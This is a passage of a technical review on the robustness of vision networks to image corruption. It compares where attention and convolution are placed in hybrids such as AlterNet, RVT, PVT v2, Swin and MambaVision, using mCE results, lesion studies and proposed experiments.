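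ConvFormer and CAFormer provide mCE values for the top row, but that family has no networks for the bottom row. Comparing T-T-C-C with C-C-C-C would show whether early attention helps an otherwise convolutional network, and comparing T-T-T-T with C-C-T-T would show whether it still helps when the late stages already use attention. If it helped only in the first comparison, early and late attention would probably improve robustness in the same way.

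The closest existing tests measure robustness to things other than common corruptions. *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition* (2020) compared self-attention networks with convolutional ones. One type of attention network was less affected by rotated and upside-down images, and attention networks were much more robust to adversarial attacks. The paper didn't test common corruptions, and it compared whole networks, so its results can't show which stages were responsible.

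Compute is an obstacle to testing T-T-C-C. d'Ascoli and colleagues called the compute needed to convert early stages a clear limitation of their method and suggested reducing it with linear-complexity attention. GSA's content attention already has linear complexity, and the GSA version of ResNet-50 with attention in all four groups takes only about 40% longer per image than the original. A network with GSA modules in groups 1 and 2 alone would therefore be practical to train. Running Shen and colleagues' five existing versions on ImageNet-C would also help, if the weights are still available.

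A simpler design with a single grid size would avoid the extra computation that early attention requires. ConViT and DeiT keep a 14×14 grid throughout, so an attention layer takes the same computation at any depth. Researchers could build one 12-block network of this kind with attention in the first six blocks and convolution in the last six, and another with the order reversed. The two would have the same number of attention layers, the same grid and almost exactly the same size and computation. Matching two four-stage networks this way would be harder because their stages often differ in length. In CAFormer-S18, for instance, stages 3 and 4 together contain 12 blocks, while stages 1 and 2 contain only 6. However, the single-grid design would test only the effect of depth, so a four-stage version would still be needed to test attention on fine grids.

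The training recipe could also affect the result. Vaswani and colleagues found that adding label smoothing and RandAugment raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points in an attention network and by 0.8 in the matching ResNet-50, while squeeze-and-excitation units added a point to the ResNet and nothing to the attention network. Each layout should therefore be trained with at least two recipes, and either all the layouts or none should have squeeze-and-excitation units. Each layout would also need several runs, because the two published scores for FAN-B-Hybrid suggest that a gap of less than a point could easily be noise. Scores should be reported for each corruption type as well as on average, since FAN-Hybrid's gains on noise and losses on pixelation barely show in its mCE.

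## Is it better to alternate convolution and attention blocks?

A network that alternates convolution and attention blocks can be more robust than a purely convolutional one, but it isn't clear that it is more robust than a network with attention only in its late stages. The main evidence comes from *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022). Park and Kim replaced some of a ResNet's convolution blocks with attention blocks, mostly at the ends of stages, and called the resulting hybrid AlterNet. It was more accurate than the ResNet on clean and corrupted images. But they report corruption results only for finished networks, and none of these was the same ResNet with all its attention in the last stages.

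### Stages as small separate networks

Park and Kim argue that attention helps most near the end of each stage. In their view, a multi-stage network behaves like a series of small models, each ending just before the next downsampling step. Designers of earlier hybrids mostly assumed that attention helps most near the end of the whole network.

As part of their evidence, they compared the features in every pair of layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This score is high when images that have similar features in one layer also have similar features in the other, even if the layers have different numbers of channels. In a ResNet and in Swin, both trained on CIFAR-100, the scores form blocks because layers resemble others in their own stage more than layers in other stages. The scores also form blocks in PiT, a ViT divided into stages, but not in the plain ViT, which keeps one grid size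 throughout, so downsampling seems to create the blocks.

Dividing a transformer into stages also improves its clean accuracy on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, the small PiT-Ti had 24.1% error, within 1.9 points of the ResNet, while ViT-S, a larger transformer without stages, had 30.4%. But neither result shows that a stage works as a separate model. Downsampling changes the grid and usually the number of channels, so some drop in similarity there would be unsurprising even if the stages depended heavily on one another.

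Park and Kim also measured the variance of the features, or how widely the values on a feature map are spread. Variance tends to grow with depth, and in the ResNet it peaks at the end of each stage. Convolutions increase it, while attention tends to reduce it by averaging values from many positions. Park and Kim conclude that an attention block should be most useful at the end of a stage, where variance is highest. Swin only partly fits this account, because in its third stage attention limits the increase in variance at the beginning but not at the end.

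The most direct evidence comes from Park and Kim, who deleted layers one at a time from trained networks and measured how much accuracy fell. They deleted 3×3 convolutions from a ResNet, and attention layers and MLPs from a Swin. The drop in accuracy rose and fell once per stage. In the ResNet, deletions hurt accuracy more in early stages than in late ones, and more at the beginning of a stage than at its end. In Swin, deleting an MLP hurt accuracy at the beginning of a stage, and deleting an attention layer seriously hurt it at the end.

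So the convolutions that the ResNet needed least were at the ends of its stages, where Swin depended on attention. This suggests replacing those convolutions with attention, although a layer that one trained network depends on won't necessarily improve a different network.

### The build-up rule

Park and Kim turn these observations into a procedure for building a hybrid:

1. Start with a convolutional network and replace every other block with an attention block, working backward from the end.
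2. If a new attention block doesn't improve performance, move to the end of an earlier stage and replace the block there instead.
3. Give the attention blocks in later stages more heads and more channels.

Step 2 makes this a search, and the resulting layout can differ between datasets and with the score that guides the search. Park and Kim used clean accuracy, and using corruption accuracy might have led to a different layout.

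Replacing every other convolution block in the network with an attention block would produce something close to Swin. An ordinary transformer also alternates, since an MLP follows each attention layer. The number of attention blocks therefore determines where an AlterNet falls between a ResNet and a transformer.

### Alter-ResNet-50

The main example, Alter-ResNet-50, starts from a version of ResNet-50 that normalizes values before each convolution instead of after, because most attention blocks also normalize first. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. Park and Kim added a fourth block to the last stage so that it had an even number of blocks and could alternate convolution and attention.

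The CIFAR-100 version has four attention blocks, and every stage except the first ends with one. Because the rule starts with the last stage, the fourth attention block should also be there, which gives this layout (C for convolution, A for attention):

```
Stage 1    C C C
Stage 2    C C C A
Stage 3    C C C C C A
Stage 4    C A C A
```

The ImageNet version has six attention blocks. Alternating strictly from the end would also give six, with two in stage 4, three in stage 3 and one in stage 2. Park and Kim attribute the higher number to the size of the dataset, since they find that attention is harder to train on little data.

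AlterNet's attention is local, as in Swin. On CIFAR-100, each position attends only to positions in its own 4×4 window, and the layer accounts for their relative positions. Swin also shifts its windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. Park and Kim left out the shift for simplicity, so only AlterNet's convolution and downsampling layers can carry information between windows.

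An attention window of fixed size covers a different share of the grid in each stage. ResNets for CIFAR usually start with a 32×32 grid and halve its width and height at each new stage. If AlterNet does the same, one window covers the whole 4×4 grid in stage 4, but only a quarter of the grid in stage 3 and a sixteenth in stage 2. Attention would then be global in the last stage and local in earlier ones, so moving an attention block to an earlier stage would change its reach as well as its depth.

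Attention blocks have 3, 6, 12 and 24 heads in stages 1 to 4, as in Swin. The CIFAR-100 version has no attention in stage 1, so it uses only the last three numbers. Park and Kim use more heads in later stages because they want the network to combine features most strongly near its end.

The comparison between AlterNet and ResNet is fairly well controlled. Park and Kim trained both from scratch on each dataset, for 300 epochs with AdamW and DeiT-style augmentation, so any overlap between the augmentation and the test corruptions helped both networks. An attention block takes almost the same computation as the convolution block it replaces, and on CIFAR-100 Alter-ResNet-50 trains about 20% faster than ResNet-50. One possible difference is the additional block in stage 4, which the standard ResNet-50 doesn't have.

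### Where attention helped and where it hurt

To choose the layout, Park and Kim replaced the ResNet's blocks one by one, following their rule, and measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 each time. Attention in stage 4 improved accuracy significantly. Two or more attention blocks in stage 3 reduced it, but a single block at the end of stage 2 improved it. They call the stage 2 result surprising because it contradicts the idea that attention is useful only late in the network, and they conclude that attention at the end of a stage is important.

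The results show that one fairly early attention block can help, but they are weak evidence that the block has to be at the end of its stage. The build-up rule never produces a network with the same block at the beginning of stage 2, so the sweep couldn't compare the two positions. Attention anywhere in stage 2 might have worked as well.

The sweep changes the number of attention blocks as well as their position. By the time attention reaches stage 2, the later stages already contain some. No two networks in the sequence have the same number of attention blocks in different places, so the sweep can't show whether spreading them out is better than keeping them together. The rule never places two attention blocks side by side within a stage, which excludes the usual late layout.

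The drop in stage 3 may be specific to small datasets. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues both found that attention in stage 3 raised their networks' clean accuracy, and CAFormer, which uses attention throughout that stage, was more robust than ConvFormer. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, about 4% as many as ImageNet. Park and Kim also attribute the drop to the small dataset. If they are right, a layout chosen on CIFAR-100 may use too little attention for ImageNet.

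Layer order made little difference in *SoLA-Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which combined standard attention with linear attention, a kind that needs less compute. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 79.12% when the two kinds alternated in stage 3 and 79.28% when the standard layers came last in that stage. In a test on 100 classes, alternating the layers gave the higher score, 88.26% compared with 88.02%.

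### Results on corrupted images

Park and Kim measured the corruption accuracy of the finished Alter-ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C. It did better than the convolutional networks ResNet and ResNeXt on both clean and corrupted images. Ordinary ViTs, by contrast, do worse than convolutional networks when trained on CIFAR-100 alone. On ImageNet, AlterNet improved significantly on ResNet, and its clean accuracy was about the same as Swin's.

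AlterNet's corruption scores appear only as points on a plot, so the direction of the improvement is clearer than its size. AlterNet is also more accurate on clean images, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is specific to corruption.

Even a large improvement over ResNet wouldn't show that alternation is better than late placement. In the CIFAR-100 layout above, three of the four attention blocks are in stages 3 and 4, where a late design would also put them, and only the block at the end of stage 2 is early. Late attention could therefore account for all of the gain in robustness. A corruption score for the network just before the stage 2 block was added would help test this, but Park and Kim give only clean accuracy for the intermediate networks.

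Another of their experiments shows that clean accuracy can't replace that score. They trained ViTs in which each position attends only to a small neighborhood around it. On CIFAR-100, neighborhoods of 3×3 and 5×5 positions gave similar clean errors, but the 5×5 network was significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C. Two layouts in the sweep could also have the same clean accuracy but differ in robustness.

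The ImageNet comparison also includes ConViT-Ti and LeViT-128S, a hybrid that uses attention after a few convolutional layers. These networks differ from AlterNet in size, block design and other ways, so comparing them doesn't test placement either. Park and Kim's frequency analysis gives some support for placing attention late, because attention in the early layers of a ViT didn't smooth features as it did in later layers.

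A direct test on CIFAR-100 would take little compute. Stage 4 of Alter-ResNet-50 has four blocks, so filling it with attention would put all the attention late while keeping the same number of attention blocks as in the alternating version. A third version could have attention at the beginning of stages 2, 3 and 4 instead of at the end. Researchers would train each version several times and test it on CIFAR-100-C. They would also have to check the parameter counts, because later stages have more channels, so replacing a block there can change the network's size more.

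### What a lesion study measures

The lesion study has a problem that affects the argument for placing attention layers at the ends of stages. Deleting a layer removes what it computed, but also gives all later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Accuracy might fall because the network needs the missing information, or because the network is sensitive to any change of the same size at that point.

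Kousar and Zia (2026) separated these two causes in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a four-stage hybrid with convolution in its first two stages. Each of the last two stages starts with Mamba blocks, which process the grid as a sequence and keep a running summary of it. Both stages end with attention blocks, as Park and Kim recommend.

Instead of deleting the output $x$ of a token mixer, Kousar and Zia replaced it with its average $\bar{x}$, one number per channel, calculated from 256 images. This changes the input to the rest of the network by

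$$\Delta = \bar{x} - x$$

For comparison, they ran the network again, keeping the original output and adding $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the channels. They call this a size-matched null. For example, if $\Delta$ at one position is (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version might be (0, 3, 2, −1). Both have length $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$ and enter at the same point, but the shuffled numbers are in the wrong channels, so they no longer correspond to what the block computed.

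The difference between the two results is the content effect:

$$C = \text{accuracy with the shuffled change} - \text{accuracy with the real change}$$

If $C$ is near zero, any change of that size would have done about the same damage, and the lesion score mostly reflects how sensitive that location is. If $C$ is clearly positive, the network depended on what the block computed. If $C$ is negative, the shuffled change did more damage than the real one.

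Kousar and Zia tested every token mixer in MambaVision's last two stages on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over ten shuffles. They did the same for every attention layer in Swin-T and DeiT-Small, which have no Mamba blocks. They also calculated a content share, which compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage. It is near 0 if shuffled changes reproduce the damage and near 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

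| Network | Average damage per block (points) | Largest content effect, either direction (points) | Blocks with a statistically significant effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled changes did almost the same damage. The real change was most damaging at the first attention block in stage 3, where it did 1.13 points of damage and the shuffled change did 1.29. An ordinary lesion study would rank this block as the most important. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points.

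The method does detect larger content effects. Replacing the second attention layer of DeiT-Small caused a 9.7-point drop, compared with 5.4 points for the shuffled change. MambaVision's effects are small partly because replacing any one of its blocks does little damage. Relative to that damage, its content share is similar to Swin-T's, so the results don't show that its blocks are unusually lacking in content.

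Shuffling can also be too harsh, because it sometimes moves large numbers into channels that normally hold small ones. This may be why DeiT-Small lost 10.1 points when the shuffled change was applied in its first layer, but only 1.4 with the real one. Kousar and Zia checked MambaVision-T with a second null, which keeps every number in its channel but randomly flips signs. The average content effect was again close to zero.

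### Are stage ends special?

Kousar and Zia didn't set out to test stage ends, but their results for individual blocks allow a check. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, for the first and last attention block in each stage, with the real change before the shuffled one:

| Network and stage | First attention block (real / shuffled) | Last attention block (real / shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
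| Swin-T, stage 1 | 6.65 / 6.33 | 1.70 / 2.35 |
| Swin-T, stage 2 | 1.85 / 1.36 | 1.92 / 0.92 |
| Swin-T, stage 3 | 1.53 / 1.23 | 0.48 / 0.59 |
| Swin-T, stage 4 | 1.75 / 1.64 | 0.81 / 2.06 |
| MambaVision-T, stage 3 | 1.13 / 1.29 | 0.29 / 0.41 |
| MambaVision-T, stage 4 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.04 |

In five of the six stages, replacing the last attention block did less damage than replacing the first. The same was true in both hybrid stages of the two larger MambaVision models. DeiT-Small has only one long stage, and replacing the last of its twelve attention layers did less damage than replacing any other.

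Park and Kim found the opposite in Swin, where deleting attention at the ends of stages did serious damage. The two lesions differ in that deleting an attention layer removes its entire output, while replacing the output with its average keeps the part that is the same for every image. If layers at stage ends contribute a large constant part that later layers rely on, deleting them would do much more damage than averaging them. The networks may also differ, since Park and Kim ran many of their experiments on CIFAR-100. Applying both lesions to one set of weights would show which difference explains the conflicting results.

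The content effects at Swin-T's stage ends don't follow a consistent pattern either. At the end of stage 2, the real change did about twice as much damage as the shuffled one, so the network depended on what that block computed. At the ends of stages 1 and 4, the shuffled change did significantly more damage, and at the end of stage 3 there was no clear difference. In MambaVision-T, the only block with a significant content effect is the last attention block of stage 4, which fits Park and Kim's claim. But in the two larger models, the block with a significant positive effect is the first of the two attention blocks in that stage.

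These results weaken the lesion-based argument for putting attention at the ends of stages. Park and Kim's lesion study had no size-matched control, so its peaks could reflect locations that are sensitive to any disturbance, and the peaks don't reappear in a similar test of Swin-T. The placement sweep isn't affected, because it trained a new network for each layout instead of damaging a trained one. If disturbances at the end of a stage are especially harmful, attention might still be useful there because it could average them out, though neither study tests this.

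Replacing one block at a time can also make attention look less important than it is. MambaVision-T lost 20.6 points when all six of its attention blocks were replaced together, about seven times the sum of the individual losses. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks, with one shuffle per stage so that the changes could still reinforce one another, caused a loss of only 7.8 points. The blocks evidently compensate for one another when only one is missing. Replacing all six Mamba blocks caused a loss of 3.9 points, but this doesn't show that attention is the more important operator, because the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks in their stage.

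Kousar and Zia repeated the single-block test on MambaVision-T with 10,000 images under each of four ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3: contrast, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and defocus blur. The last attention blocks of stages 3 and 4 had no significant content effect under any of them. The largest effects were at other positions in stage 3 under Gaussian noise. The real change lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than the shuffled one for the first Mamba block there, and by 4.0 points less for the first attention block.

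The corruption results therefore don't show that attention at the end of a stage has a special role. But lesioning a trained network shows only which blocks that network depends on, and a network trained with its attention elsewhere might depend on different ones. Kousar and Zia suggest training hybrids with the blocks in different positions to separate the effect of the operator from the effect of its depth.

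## What does convolution inside every transformer block add?

Adding small convolutions to a transformer, while keeping attention in every block, usually lowers its corruption error. In the best-documented tests, mCE fell by about 2 points in DeiT-S and by 7 to 8 points in two sizes of Swin, while clean accuracy rose by less than a point. So attention can't be the only source of robustness in networks that use both convolution and attention. The gains seem to be largest in transformers that work on fine grids.

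### Two ways to add convolution

The first method changes the feed-forward layer, which is another name for a transformer block's MLP. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *PVT v2*, added a convolution in the middle of it. With the sizes used in DeiT-S, the convolutional version works like this:

1. A learned matrix expands the 384 numbers at each position to 1,536.
2. The layer arranges the positions as a grid and applies a 3×3 depthwise convolution. A border of zeros, one position wide, keeps the grid the same size.
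3. A nonlinear function called GELU is applied to each number.
4. A second matrix reduces the 1,536 numbers to 384.

In symbols, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the two matrices,

$$y = W_2\,\text{GELU}\big(\text{DWConv}_{3\times3}(W_1 x)\big)$$

DeiT also has a class token, which collects information for the final classification. This token has no place on the grid, so it skips the convolution. The filters add 9 × 1,536 = 13,824 weights per block, compared with about 1.2 million in the two matrices. In each block, the convolution lets a position exchange information with its eight neighbors, in addition to the exchange through attention.

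The second method is overlapping patch embedding, which CvT also uses. DeiT's patch step is a convolution with a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time, and the overlapping version uses a larger filter with the same step. For a step of $S$ pixels, PVT v2 uses a filter of width $2S-1$ and a zero border of width $S-1$. This gives the same filter sizes as CvT, 7×7 in the first stage ($S=4$) and 3×3 in later ones ($S=2$). Tian and colleagues used a filter of width $p+2k$ for patches of width $p$, which extends each patch by $k$ pixels on every side. For DeiT with $k=1$, the filter is 18×18 and the grid is still 14×14.

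In PVT v2, Wang, Xie and colleagues made both changes and also removed the fixed position codes used in the first version of PVT. The new version is far more robust. PVTv2-B2 has an mCE of 52.6, compared with 66.9 for PVTv1-S, which is about the same size. Clean accuracy also rose, from 79.8% to 82.0%. The improvement led Tian and colleagues to test the two convolutional changes in other transformers.

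### Changing one component of DeiT-Ti

Mao and colleagues had already tested similar changes in 2021. They started with DeiT-Ti, changed one component at a time and measured the effect. Their main text reports accuracy under an adversarial attack, but their appendix gives the mCE values:

| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with three heads | 72.2 | 71.1 |
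| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 69.2 |
| Attention-based patch embedding | 74.9 | 69.6 |
| Convolutional feed-forward layers | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of all positions instead of a class token | 72.4 | 70.0 |
| Windowed attention | 69.1 | 76.9 |
| Eight heads | 73.9 | 67.7 |
| One head | 69.0 | 79.5 |

Convolutional feed-forward layers helped most, lowering mCE by 6.1 points. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the improvement, because the eight-head version has the same clean accuracy (73.9%) but an mCE 2.7 points higher.

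The convolutional patch embedding gave a weaker result. Its mCE was 1.9 points lower than the original's, so a convolutional stem doesn't necessarily make a ViT less robust, though results from convolutional networks had suggested it might. But clean accuracy also rose by 1.4 points, which should have lowered mCE by 3.0 points at the rate seen earlier between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S. The attention-based embedding, which relates neighboring pixels through self-attention, had higher clean accuracy than the convolutional one but a slightly worse mCE.

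The appendix also gives an mCE of 69.0 for DeiT-Ti with four heads, so ConViT-Ti's extra head alone could account for 2.1 points of its 2.7-point advantage.

### Attention on finer and coarser grids

Mao and colleagues also made variants of DeiT-Ti by moving some of its 12 blocks to other grid sizes. V1 is the original network, and all the variants use attention in every block.

| Variant | Blocks on the 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 grids | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
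|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0, 0, 12, 0 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| V2 | 0, 0, 10, 2 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| V3 | 0, 2, 10, 0 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| V4 | 0, 2, 8, 2 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| V5 | 2, 2, 8, 0 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| V6 | 2, 2, 6, 2 | 76.4 | 71.6 |

Moving two blocks to the 28×28 grid raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points but worsened mCE by 5.3 points from V1 to V3 and by 4.6 from V2 to V4. Moving two more to the 56×56 grid changed mCE by less than half a point and more than doubled the computation. Ending with two blocks on the 7×7 grid lowered mCE by 4.2 to 5.2 points.

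These results don't isolate the effect of early attention, because the variants also differ in patch size and width. A network that starts on a 28×28 grid has smaller patches, and larger patches also improved robustness in convolutional networks. The blocks on that grid are half as wide as DeiT-Ti's, and those on the 7×7 grid are twice as wide. Two wide blocks add roughly 2.7 million weights to a network that had 5.7 million, so some of V2's improvement may come from size. No variant uses convolution on the fine grids, so the experiment doesn't test whether convolution would have done better there.

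### The Robust Vision Transformer

Mao and colleagues combined the changes that helped into the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). It has a convolutional patch embedding, V2's arrangement of blocks, more attention heads, convolutional feed-forward layers and no class token. The last column gives the estimated mCE of a DeiT with the same clean accuracy, calculated as for ConViT.

| Size | DeiT's mCE | RVT's clean accuracy (%) | RVT's mCE | Estimated mCE of a DeiT with that accuracy |
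|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti | 71.1 | 78.4 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| S | 54.6 | 81.7 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| B | 48.5 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 47.0 |

RVT has a lower mCE than DeiT at every size, by 12.9, 4.5 and 1.2 points from smallest to largest, but its mCE is close to what would be expected from its clean accuracy. When tested alone in DeiT-Ti, the convolutional feed-forward layers gave a better mCE than expected from clean accuracy, but other parts of RVT, such as the new patch embedding, gave a worse one. RVT-Ti also has 8.6 million parameters, about 50% more than DeiT-Ti, while the two larger pairs are nearly equal in size.

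An extended version, RVT*, has mCE values of 57.0, 49.4 and 46.8. It multiplies each query-key score by a learned weight for that pair of positions, which lets the network reduce the influence of unhelpful pairs. Its training also applies random crops, flips and slight Gaussian noise to individual patches. Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so the RVT* scores don't isolate the effect of architecture. These two additions alone also lowered DeiT-Ti's mCE from 71.1 to 67.9.

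It is less clear whether plain RVT had the same augmentation as DeiT. Mao and colleagues write that their other training settings match DeiT's, which would include RandAugment, but also that they are "not considering RandAugment" because it overlaps with ImageNet-C. If they trained RVT without it, RVT was at a disadvantage in the comparison, and its scores may understate how robust its architecture is.

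### Adding convolution to DeiT, Swin and CvT

Tian and colleagues tested overlapping patches and convolutional feed-forward layers separately and together. In 2022 they reported results for DeiT-S and Swin-T. Tian, Wu and colleagues, in *The Role of ViT Design and Training in Robustness To Common Corruptions*, the later journal version, added Swin-B and CvT-13. The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in brackets:

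| Network | Original | Overlapping patches | Convolutional feed-forward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 54.60 (79.8%) | 52.40 (80.5%) | 52.41 (79.9%) | 52.29 (80.0%) |
| Swin-T | 61.96 (81.2%) | 56.11 (81.5%) | 55.28 (81.8%) | 54.10 (82.0%) |
| Swin-B | 54.45 (83.4%) | 50.43 (83.1%) | 48.36 (83.8%) | 47.25 (83.9%) |

The column for overlapping patches shows each network's result at the best width tested ($k=1$ for DeiT-S, 4 for Swin-T and 6 for Swin-B), which slightly favors overlapping patches. The exact width matters little, since Swin-T already improved by 4.2 points with $k=1$.

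The journal version reports a combined improvement of 12.68 points for Swin-B, but this appears to be a mistake. The mCE falls from 54.45 to 47.25, a difference of 7.20. Subtracting 47.25 from 59.93, Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet-3DCC, gives 12.68, so someone probably used the wrong column.

Neither clean accuracy nor size can explain the result for Swin-T. With both changes, Swin-T has 28.5 million parameters, a clean accuracy of 82.0% and an mCE of 54.10. The unmodified Swin-S is larger, at 49.6 million parameters, and has a higher clean accuracy, at 83.2%, but its mCE is slightly worse, at 54.92. In DeiT-S, the convolutional feed-forward layers lowered mCE by 2.2 points while clean accuracy rose by only 0.1.

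The effects of the two changes overlap. Separately, they lowered Swin-T's mCE by 5.9 and 6.7 points, but together they lowered it by only 7.9. In DeiT-S, using both was barely better than using either one. Both changes may correct the same weakness, perhaps the lack of information exchange between neighboring patches.

With both changes, accuracy on ImageNet-3DCC also rose, from 57.6% to 58.9% for DeiT-S and from 55.9% to 58.5% for Swin-T. Swin-B gained between 4.3 and 4.5 points, depending on which table in the journal version is used for the baseline.

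When Tian and colleagues removed the overlap between CvT-13's patches, its mCE rose from 57.2 to 65.0 and its clean accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.0%. So at least one of CvT's convolutions helps a lot, despite the network's weak score against DeiT-S. Adding convolution to CvT's feed-forward layers lowered mCE to 54.8, although clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. PVTv2-B1 has both overlapping patches and convolution in its feed-forward layers. Removing one of them raised its mCE from 62.7 to 63.5, and removing the other raised it to 67.1.

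### Which corruptions improve

In DeiT-S, the largest improvement was on pixelation. Convolutional feed-forward layers lowered the corruption error for pixelated images from 59.1 to 50.5, and overlapping patches lowered it to 52.1. Overlapping patches also lowered the error for JPEG compression from 60.4 to 56.1, and both methods lowered the errors for noise by 2 to 3 points. The feed-forward convolution made almost no difference to the error for frost, and overlapping patches slightly raised the error for elastic distortion.

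In FAN-Hybrid, replacing the early blocks with convolution had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy on pixelation. The results don't conflict, because FAN-ViT already has a depthwise convolution in every block. Convolution seems to help with pixelation when it is added to attention blocks, but not necessarily when it replaces them.

Tian and colleagues also added noise at one spatial frequency at a time, with high frequencies corresponding to fine detail. The original Swin-T was sensitive to high-frequency noise. Overlapping patches reduced this sensitivity somewhat, while convolutional feed-forward layers reduced it greatly and also helped with low-frequency noise.

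### Was the training the same?

Tian and colleagues found that changing the training recipe could shift mCE as much as the new architecture did. Removing Mixup raised DeiT-S's mCE from 54.6 to 60.0 and Swin-T's from 62.0 to 66.6. Removing RandAugment instead raised the two scores to 57.9 and 65.1.

Tian and colleagues apparently kept data augmentation fixed. According to the 2022 paper, the networks kept DeiT's augmentation, and according to the journal version, each network kept its own unless otherwise specified. All the modified networks trained for 300 epochs. But the scores for the original DeiT-S and Swin networks match those of the official weights, so Tian and colleagues apparently didn't retrain them. Different groups therefore trained the original and modified networks, and a small difference in code or settings could have affected the comparison.

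For their augmentation tests, they did train DeiT-S and Swin-T themselves. Without random erasing, which blanks out part of a training image, DeiT-S had an mCE of 54.55 and Swin-T had 61.40, both within 0.6 points of the official networks. Retraining alone is therefore unlikely to explain Swin-T's 7.9-point improvement, and it probably doesn't explain DeiT-S's 2.3-point improvement either. The smaller gain is less certain, though, because each result seems to come from a single run.

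### Attention isn't the only source of robustness

In these experiments, adding a small amount of convolution while keeping attention reduced corruption error. If a hybrid is more robust than a plain transformer, its convolutions may be part of the reason. The effect can also be large, as Swin-T's improvement is greater than CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer at any model size on 224-pixel images.

Attention also improves robustness. CAFormer, which replaces convolution with attention in ConvFormer's late stages, is more robust than ConvFormer. Each operator has therefore lowered corruption error in a network that already used the other, and the two may improve robustness in partly different ways.

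The benefit may also come from local mixing in general rather than from convolution specifically. In DeiT-Ti, the attention-based patch embedding achieved nearly the same mCE as the convolutional one. Tian and colleagues also tried feed-forward convolutions whose filters adapted to each image, but these gave no extra robustness. Their mCE was 53.3 in DeiT-S, against 52.4 for ordinary convolutions, and both versions scored 55.3 in Swin-T. A useful control would replace the learned 3×3 filters with a fixed average of the nine positions. If mCE fell by the same amount, mixing neighboring positions would be enough without learned filters.

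### Does windowed attention harm robustness?

In a test by Mao and colleagues, limiting attention to windows raised DeiT-Ti's mCE by 5.8 points. It also lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, which is enough to explain the increase. The one-head DeiT-Ti has almost the same clean accuracy as the windowed version, and its mCE is 2.6 points higher. There is therefore no sign that windowed attention made the network especially sensitive to corruption, although Mao and colleagues conclude that it may harm robustness and suggest that the loss of long-range connections is partly responsible.

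Even the adversarial results are mixed. Windowed attention lowered accuracy from 22.3% to 21.0% under a single-step attack but raised it from 6.2% to 9.0% under a stronger, multi-step attack.

The fine grid or small patches may explain more of Swin's poor mCE than its windows do, although the result is often taken as evidence against windows. The original PVT doesn't use windows, but like Swin it starts on a 56×56 grid with 4-pixel patches. PVTv1-S has an mCE 12.3 points worse than DeiT-S, with the same clean accuracy and a similar size. Mao and colleagues' own variants also became less robust when some blocks moved to a finer grid. An effect of the grid or patches would also fit the larger gains from convolution in Swin than in DeiT-S. However, a 3×3 convolution also carries information across window borders, so windows could still be part of the problem.

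Park and Kim found that local attention trains better than global attention, which seems to contradict Mao and colleagues, but the experiments differ in almost every respect. Park and Kim trained on CIFAR-100, and a restriction that prevents overfitting on a small dataset may hurt on a large one. Their neighborhoods also overlap, so information can spread across the whole grid over several layers. Fixed windows have borders, and DeiT-Ti has no later downsampling to merge the windows. The gap in robustness between Park and Kim's 3×3 and 5×5 neighborhoods also suggests that attention can train well and still be too local for good robustness.

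To separate these explanations, one could train DeiT-S on ImageNet with global attention, fixed windows and overlapping neighborhoods, each with and without convolutional feed-forward layers. If convolution helped the fixed-window version much more than the other two, it would probably be because convolution carries information across window borders. If it helped all three equally, Swin's larger gain would more likely come from its fine grid.

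## How could attention make features less sensitive to corruption?

The best-supported explanation is averaging. Each output of an attention layer is a weighted average of values from many positions, and random noise partly cancels out in an average. Some experiments support this explanation by showing that adding averaging to a network can lower corruption error. Researchers have also suggested that attention helps because its weights adapt to the image, because it flattens the loss surface, or because it separates objects from their backgrounds, but the evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational.

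### How averaging reduces noise

Suppose the noise $n_j$ at each position $j$ has variance $s^2$ and is independent of the noise elsewhere. If attention gives the positions weights $a_j$, the noise in the output has variance

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_j a_j n_j\Big) = s^2 \sum_j a_j^2$$

With four equal weights of 0.25, the squared weights sum to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so the average has a quarter of the original noise variance. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is about 0.94 and almost all the noise remains. Attention therefore removes much noise only if it spreads its weight over several positions. Those positions also need similar content, because averaging an object with its background blurs the features as well as reducing the noise.

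The residual connection weakens the effect, because it adds the noisy original value back to the average. If four positions have the same true value and equal weights, and the value matrix leaves the values unchanged, the sum has twice the signal and a noise variance of $(1.25^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)\,s^2 = 1.75\,s^2$. Relative to the square of the signal, the noise variance falls to 44% of its original level. Without the residual connection, it would fall to 25%.

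Averaging also works less well when a corruption affects nearby positions in the same way. If the noise at any two positions has correlation $\rho$, the output variance becomes

$$s^2\Big[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j a_j^2\Big]$$

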